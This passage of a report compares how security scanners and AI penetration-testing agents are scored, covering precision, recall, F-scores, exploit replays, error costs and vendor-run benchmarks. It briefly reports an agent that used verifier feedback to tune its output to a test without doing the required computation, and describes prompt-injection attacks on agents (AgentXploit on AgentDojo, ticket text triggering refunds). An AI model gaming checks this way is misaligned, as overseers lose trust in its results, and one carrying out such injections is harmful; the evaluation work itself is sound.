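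The share upheld was probably lower for the recent releases because the researchers selected them only for code that matched a suspicious pattern, and many had no vulnerability of the kind the scanner was built to find. Any automatic success on a package without such a vulnerability is false. The precision of a scanner's confirmed findings may therefore be much higher on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities than on new software. Ni and colleagues also warn that their manual rules were strict, so some of the 48 rejected exploits on recent releases may reflect real vulnerabilities.

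Feedback from the verifier can also cause false confirmations. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, on a general computing benchmark, used partial feedback to tune its output to the test without doing the required computation. Lee and Brumley guard against this by telling the agent only which steps it has achieved and by changing the secret values every time it submits an attack.

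Replaying an attack catches accidents, such as a refund left over from an earlier test, but not wrong explanations, since the password in the test shop, for example, will work every time. A better check is to remove the suspected cause and repeat the attack. If the testers stop ticket text from reaching the model and the refund still goes through, the ticket was not the cause. Li and colleagues did something similar when they removed the shell. Lee and Brumley count a bug as triggered only if the same input has different effects on the vulnerable and repaired versions.

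### Real vulnerabilities that resist confirmation

A scanner can also correctly identify a vulnerability but fail to exploit it. In Koyalwar's tests, models often named the right flaw and technique, then sent a malformed request or attacked the wrong machine. A scorer who saw only the final result couldn't distinguish these execution failures from a failure to find the flaw.

A scanner will leave more real vulnerabilities unconfirmed if it tries only once or is told only that an attempt failed. Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit's attacking agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that specifies where the attacker can insert text. The agent's success rate rose from 48.0% initially to 79.2% after 50 rounds of revising its attacks. It reached only 69.1% when it could not see the target's responses or a record of the target's actions.

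Replays can also miss an attack that works only occasionally, just as a scanner with too few queries can. If replays are independent, an attack that works one time in ten fails five in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so testers who used five replays would wrongly reject it more often than not. They would need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. By the same 95% standard, five replays are enough only for attacks that work at least about 45% of the time.

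Requiring every replay to succeed is much stricter. Lee and Brumley credit an exploit only if it works in all three rounds of a test, and they acknowledge that this undercounts unreliable exploits. An exploit that works 90% of the time passes such a test 73% of the time, and one that works half the time passes only 12.5% of the time. The agent can resubmit without limit, which makes the rule less strict. The rule also suits their aim of measuring whether models can build dependable browser exploits.

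The same rule would suit the support agent poorly, because an attacker who can submit 100 tickets can still benefit if only 10 produce a refund. It seems better to treat one externally verified success in a clean environment as confirmation, provided the testers have also checked the cause, and to report separately how often the attack works, for example in 3 of 30 replays.

This affects how to interpret the one Scanner A exploit that the testers did not uphold. If the payment records from the original test show a refund that nothing else could have caused, the exploit is real but unreliable, and the failed replays don't disprove it. If the scanner had only a log of the tool call, it marked the finding as confirmed too soon.

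Replays are just as important when testers check a repair. Gandhi and colleagues applied their scanner's recommended fixes to 55 findings and replayed the attack on each one three times. For 47, the attack failed all three times and the skill still worked. Three failed replays are good evidence that a fix works if the attack had succeeded nearly every time before it. But an attack that succeeds one time in ten would fail three replays 73% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

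### Deciding what to fix

A developer who fixed only the confirmed findings would leave a critical vulnerability in place with either scanner, because the scanner had failed to exploit it. If A's rejected exploit was one of its 10 wrong findings, then 6 of the 15 findings it left unconfirmed are real, and one of those is critical. B left two findings unconfirmed, a wrong one and a critical vulnerability.

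A confirmed exploit may also be minor, because confirmation shows that an effect occurred but not how serious it would be in the real application. Eight of the nine reference vulnerabilities that A confirmed are not critical. A planted secret can show that an attacker can read a file, but the real file might contain only public product descriptions.

The real application may also have defences that the test copy lacks. Liang and colleagues checked seven of their successful attacks against ten standard web firewall rules, and four triggered at least one rule. Such a firewall might block those four as written, although an attacker could try to reword them. The other three, including a prompt injection hidden in a file, would have passed the ten rules.

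## Ranking scanners when the measures disagree

Scanner A has higher recall and slightly higher confirmed recall, while Scanner B has higher precision and critical recall. A developer who can use only one has to decide which difference matters most. Many benchmarks combine precision and recall into a single number, the F-score, which leaves this question unanswered.

### The F-score and its parameter

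With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The Fβ score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. A scanner with 100% recall and 1% precision has an F1 of about 2%, although the ordinary average of the two is about 50%. Setting β to 1 weights precision and recall equally, higher values favour recall, and lower values favour precision (*A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, 2020).

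Sources describe the size of this preference differently. According to Ubl and Dodds (2026), in *DeepsecBench*, a benchmark from the web-hosting company Vercel, F2 weights recall twice as much as precision. *RealVuln* puts it at four times. Both descriptions are defensible. Recall has β² = 4 times the weight of precision in the harmonic mean, but a small gain in either one is worth the same when recall is twice as high as precision. The formula is easier to interpret in counts:

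F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / [(1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP]

Each missed vulnerability counts β² times as much as a false positive. Using distinct findings and counting A's two unlisted ones as wrong, A has a precision of 14/26 and a recall of 14/20, while B has 9/10 and 9/20:

| Score | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| F0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| F3 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

Which scanner ranks higher on Fβ depends on β. The two tie at β ≈ 0.97, so their F1 scores are nearly equal. If the testers added A's two unlisted vulnerabilities to the list, A would lead on F1 by 0.67 to 0.56. None of these scores depends on severity or exploit confirmation, so they would stay the same if B's four critical vulnerabilities were trivial.

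β also determines how speculative a scanner's findings can be before they lower its expected score. An extra finding raises the expected F-score if its chance of describing a new listed vulnerability exceeds F_β / (1 + β²). For A, that threshold is 45% under F0.5, 30% under F1 and 7% under F3.

A high F-score can mean very little when most of the test cases are vulnerable. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) tested ways of sorting 189 reports about ordinary JavaScript packages, and 137 of those reports described exploitable flaws. Labelling every report "vulnerable" gave an F1 of 0.84. A tool that accepted only the flaws it could exploit had perfect precision and 51% recall, but its F1 was 0.68. The best trained model scored 0.92. When the researchers reweighted the test to have four harmless reports for each exploitable one, that model's F1 fell to 0.62,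 and the F1 from labelling every report "vulnerable" fell to 0.33.

F-scores from different tests are not comparable, and each should be reported beside the score that flagging everything would get on the same test. In *CatchBench* (2026), which scores audits of AI agents' configurations, a set of scanning rules had an F1 of 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every declared capability.

### Which kind of error matters more

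The usual argument for favouring recall is that a missed vulnerability may lead to a breach, while a false alarm takes up some of a developer's time. Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time*, puts that time at about an hour. *SkillAudit* (2026) gives the same reason for judging its scanner of agent skills mainly by recall. The scanner detected 90.9% of 186 planted findings, but it also over-reported.

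The argument for favouring precision is that reviewers have limited time, and vulnerabilities stay in the application if nobody reads the report. RealVuln cites a Ghost Security study that classified 91% of 2,166 findings from conventional code scanners as noise, and notes that practitioners increasingly ignore such tools. It also cites a rule of thumb that developers stop trusting a scanner when its false-positive rate exceeds about 30%, but calls this a usability concern, not a security one. However, it is also a security concern if the loss of trust leaves real vulnerabilities unfixed.

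Sinanan-Singh reports that the data company Appen tested 21 models on 141 vulnerabilities in ordinary web applications. None of the five models with the highest recall were among the five with the highest F1. Mistral Medium 3.5 had 57.5% recall but produced 586 findings and came last on F1. Some of the findings that didn't match any of the 141 vulnerabilities may be real, and Appen is still checking them.

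### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose a false alarm costs the shop $100 of a developer's time, and a missed vulnerability has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, for an expected cost of $1,000. Ignore the time spent on correct findings, and again count the unlisted ones as wrong. A missed 6 vulnerabilities and raised 12 false alarms, and B missed 11 and raised 1:

cost of A = 6 × $1,000 + 12 × $100 = $7,200  
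cost of B = 11 × $1,000 + 1 × $100 = $11,100

A has the lower total cost. If a miss costs m and a false alarm costs f, the totals are equal when 6m + 12f = 11m + f, or m = 2.2f. B's total is lower only if a miss costs less than 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a simulation of analysts reviewing security alerts, also assumes that a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. It tests ratios from 5 to 20, and A's total would be lower throughout that range.

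β is not this cost ratio, although people often interpret it that way. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security alerts, describes β as the relative cost of a miss and a false alarm, and RealVuln argues that weighting precision and recall equally assumes equal costs. But F1 ranks scanners by errors per vulnerability found, which is 18/14 = 1.29 for A and 12/9 = 1.33 for B, so A has the higher F1. If a miss and a false alarm each cost $100, A's errors cost $1,800 and B's cost only $1,200. A developer who knows the costs should calculate the total directly.

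The cost argument for recall also depends on which vulnerabilities a scanner misses. A missed three critical vulnerabilities and three others, and B missed one critical and ten others. If an ordinary miss still costs $1,000 and a critical one costs c, then:

cost of A = 3c + $3,000 + $1,200  
cost of B = c + $10,000 + $100

These are equal at c = $2,950, so B is cheaper if a critical miss costs more than about three times as much as an ordinary one. That seems very likely, given what "critical" means. The examples people use to argue for recall, such as a breach that has to be explained to the board, are mostly about critical vulnerabilities, so here they favour B, even though its overall recall is lower.

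The calculation assumes that developers read every finding. It also treats the losses as independent, although fixing one flaw can block an attack that needs two. The dollar amounts are guesses, so the tie points are more useful than the totals. A developer may not know what a missed vulnerability costs but still be confident that it costs more than 2.2 false alarms.

### RealVuln and the choice of F3

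RealVuln compares 15 scanners on ordinary code, from 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications. The reference set has 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. A scanner that flags a trap gets a false positive. The main ranking uses F3, and if a scanner fails to produce output for an application, all of that application's vulnerabilities count as missed. Results for six of the scanners, as of March 2026, were:

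| Scanner | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 26.3% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Snyk Code | 28.2% | 16.7% | 21.0 | 17.4 |

Kolega.Dev leads by more than 20 points under F3 but comes sixth under F1, behind five general-purpose language models. It overtakes Sonnet 4.6 when β reaches about 1.3. It would come eleventh under F0.5, calculated from the published precision and recall.

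John Pellew and Faizan Raza, who wrote the paper, work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev and describe the scanner as optimised for F3. A vendor that chooses both its product's design goal and the benchmark's main score has a good chance of coming first, though that doesn't make the result false. Pellew and Raza criticise other vendors' benchmarks for the same conflict of interest, but they disclose their own, print the F1 scores, and publish the labels, scanner outputs and scoring code.

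The argument for recall may still be right for some users. The published rates imply that Kolega.Dev missed about 210 fewer vulnerabilities than Sonnet 4.6 and raised about 770 more false alarms. It would therefore be the better choice for a company that considers a miss more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm and has enough people to review all the alarms.

The paper's results only partly support its claim that specialised security scanners beat general-purpose models, which beat rule-based tools, under every weighting. Five general models had higher F1 scores than Kolega.Dev, and the only other specialised scanner came fourteenth under F3. But all ten general models had higher precision and higher recall than all three rule-based tools, so they would rank above them under any value of β.

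A later post by Hasan, a member of the RealVuln team, leaves out most of this detail. *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* ranks the scanners by recall alone, with the company's own product first at 95% and the next at 58%. The post praises Grok 4.20's precision but doesn't give the precision of the company's product, so readers can't tell how many false alarms came with the 95% recall.

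Snyk Code's results show how much a benchmark's design can affect a scanner's score. It found 16.7% of the vulnerabilities in RealVuln but 82.4% in VulnBench 2.0, where it came first. Snyk employees built VulnBench 2.0, and Tal and colleagues disclose that Snyk staff had written four of its 20 applications for earlier work. The choice of applications and vulnerabilities is a more likely cause of the gap than lenient matching, because VulnBench 2.0's matching rule is mostly stricter than RealVuln's. VulnBench 2.0 lists flaws in which an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation, the kind of path that Snyk Code is built to trace. RealVuln also counts missing authentication, even where a teaching application leaves it out on purpose.

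Publishing the data lets outsiders correct the scoring and apply a different β, but the results still depend on the choice of applications and vulnerabilities.

### Ethiack's comparison of penetration-testing agents

Ethiack, a company that sells automated security testing, compared AI penetration-testing agents on the 108 vulnerabilities that Conde and colleagues listed in three ordinary applications, using the same matching protocol. Each agent received only a web address and an instruction to find and exploit everything, and ran three times on each target. The paper covers only other developers' agents.

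Ethiack's blog posts add its own agent, Hackian. Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* reports the following leads, in percentage points, over two agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Hackian's lead over | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 12.3 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| PentAGI | 16.7 | 13.9 | 21.1 |

Hackian had higher precision and recall than both rivals, so no choice of β would rank either of them first. Strix, another agent, was more precise than Hackian (about 95% to 91%), but its recall was about 31 percentage points lower.

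The p-value for Hackian's F1 lead over Claude Code is 0.02, which means a gap this large would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good on these targets. Ethiack also reports an effect size, Cohen's d, of 3.0, meaning the gap is three times the typical variation between runs. With three runs per agent, however, d is the test statistic behind the p-value divided by about 1.22, so it isn't separate evidence that the gap is real. Neither number shows whether Hackian would lead on other applications, because both compare the gap with variation between runs on the same three applications.

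The conflict of interest here is also harder to deal with than a choice of β. Conde (2026) explains in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World* that Ethiack built the evaluation to find out whether its own agent was improving, which it normally judges by F1. If Ethiack tuned Hackian on these targets, Hackian's score would partly reflect that tuning, while the open-source rivals ran with default settings. Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One* admits that readers should distrust a company whose product wins its own benchmark, and invites them to repeat the test with the public targets and list. A test on new applications chosen by someone else would be more convincing.

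The comparisons between other companies' agents are less exposed to this problem and show the usual disagreement between measures. With Sonnet 4.6, PentAGI beat Strix by 12.4 points on F1 but trailed it by 0.3 points on F0.5. Combining the findings of all three runs nearly doubled Strix's recall with little loss of precision, and gave it the highest F0.5 of the agents in the paper. Combining PentAGI's runs pushed its F0.5 below its single-run average because false positives accumulated.

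### Alternatives to a single score

Testers can instead set a minimum precision and compare recall among the scanners that meet it. If a scanner gives each finding a confidence score, testers can accept findings in descending order of confidence and record the highest recall at which precision still meets the minimum. A scanner without confidence scores either passes or fails. With a minimum of 80%, scanner B passes with a recall of 45% and scanner A fails, unless A can drop enough of its wrong findings.

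In RealVuln, a minimum precision of 30% would put Kolega.Dev first, a minimum of 75% would put Sonnet 4.6 first, and only Grok 4.20 would meet a minimum of 90%. The choice of minimum therefore affects the result as much as the choice of β, but a security team can explain it more easily. A minimum of 75% means that at most one finding in four is a false positive. Conde and colleagues suggest this approach for large deployments, where even Claude Code's precision of 81% might produce too many false positives.

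A strict cutoff can be unfair in small tests. B got 9 of its 10 findings right, which exactly meets a 90% minimum for precision, but one more wrong finding would lower its precision to 82% and disqualify it. The 95% interval for its precision is about 60% to 98%.

Another option is to rank scanners by how many vulnerabilities a reviewer would find by reading a fixed number of findings. If the shop's developer has time to read ten, they can read all of B's findings and discover nine listed vulnerabilities. Ten of A's 26 distinct findings, read in random order, would reveal an average of 10 × 14/26 = 5.4. The developer would have to read about 17 of A's findings to match B.

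Scanners rarely list findings at random, however. If A put its best findings first, the first ten could reveal ten vulnerabilities. Scoring scanners under a review budget therefore measures how well they order their findings, which an F-score calculated from the full report does not. The budget should be set in hours if some findings take much longer to check than others.

### A profile of all the measures

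The last alternative is to report the measures separately, with their counts and their variation between runs. So far, A and B have had one run each. Suppose the testers run each scanner twice more. A finds 11 and 13 of the 20 vulnerabilities, including 1 and 2 of the critical ones, and B finds 9 and 8, including 4 and 3. Except for the ranges, the table shows the first run:

| Measure | Scanner A | Scanner B |
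|---|---|---|
| Recall | 14/20 = 70% | 9/20 = 45% |
| Recall, range over three runs | 55–70% | 40–45% |
| Precision, unlisted findings counted as wrong | 14/26 = 54% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Precision after review of unlisted findings | 16/26 = 62% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Critical recall | 2/5 = 40% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Critical recall, range over three runs | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Confirmed recall | 9/20 = 45% | 8/20 = 40% |
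| Precision among confirmed findings | 10/11 = 91% | 8/8 = 100% |
| Repeated findings | 4 | 0 |

The order of the scanners on recall and critical recall is the same in all three runs, so it probably isn't an accident of one run. The 5-point gap in confirmed recall amounts to a single vulnerability and shouldn't influence the choice. *After the Party* (2026) similarly does not rank three scanners of agent skills on precision, although their measured precision ranges from 51% to 75%, because two of the intervals overlap.

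A profile can also show that even the best scanner isn't good enough. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested three existing skill scanners in fixed configurations, along with a simple classifier based on the words in each skill. The classifier had the best combined score, detecting 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. Cisco's scanner flagged 1.1% of harmless skills but detected only 2.5% of malicious ones. Neither is suitable for someone who needs both high recall and few false alarms.

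The developer may be able to use more than one scanner. Together, A and B found 16 of the 20 vulnerabilities and 4 of the 5 critical ones, with at most 13 false alarms. At $1,000 per miss and $100 per false alarm, using both would cost at most $5,300, compared with $7,200 for A alone, not counting the cost of running B. The best pair may not be the two scanners with the highest individual scores, because a second scanner helps only if it finds vulnerabilities the first one misses. In VulnBench 2.0, Snyk Code and Claude Code with Opus 5 together found 101 of 108 vulnerabilities, and the other five comparable configurations found none of the remaining seven.
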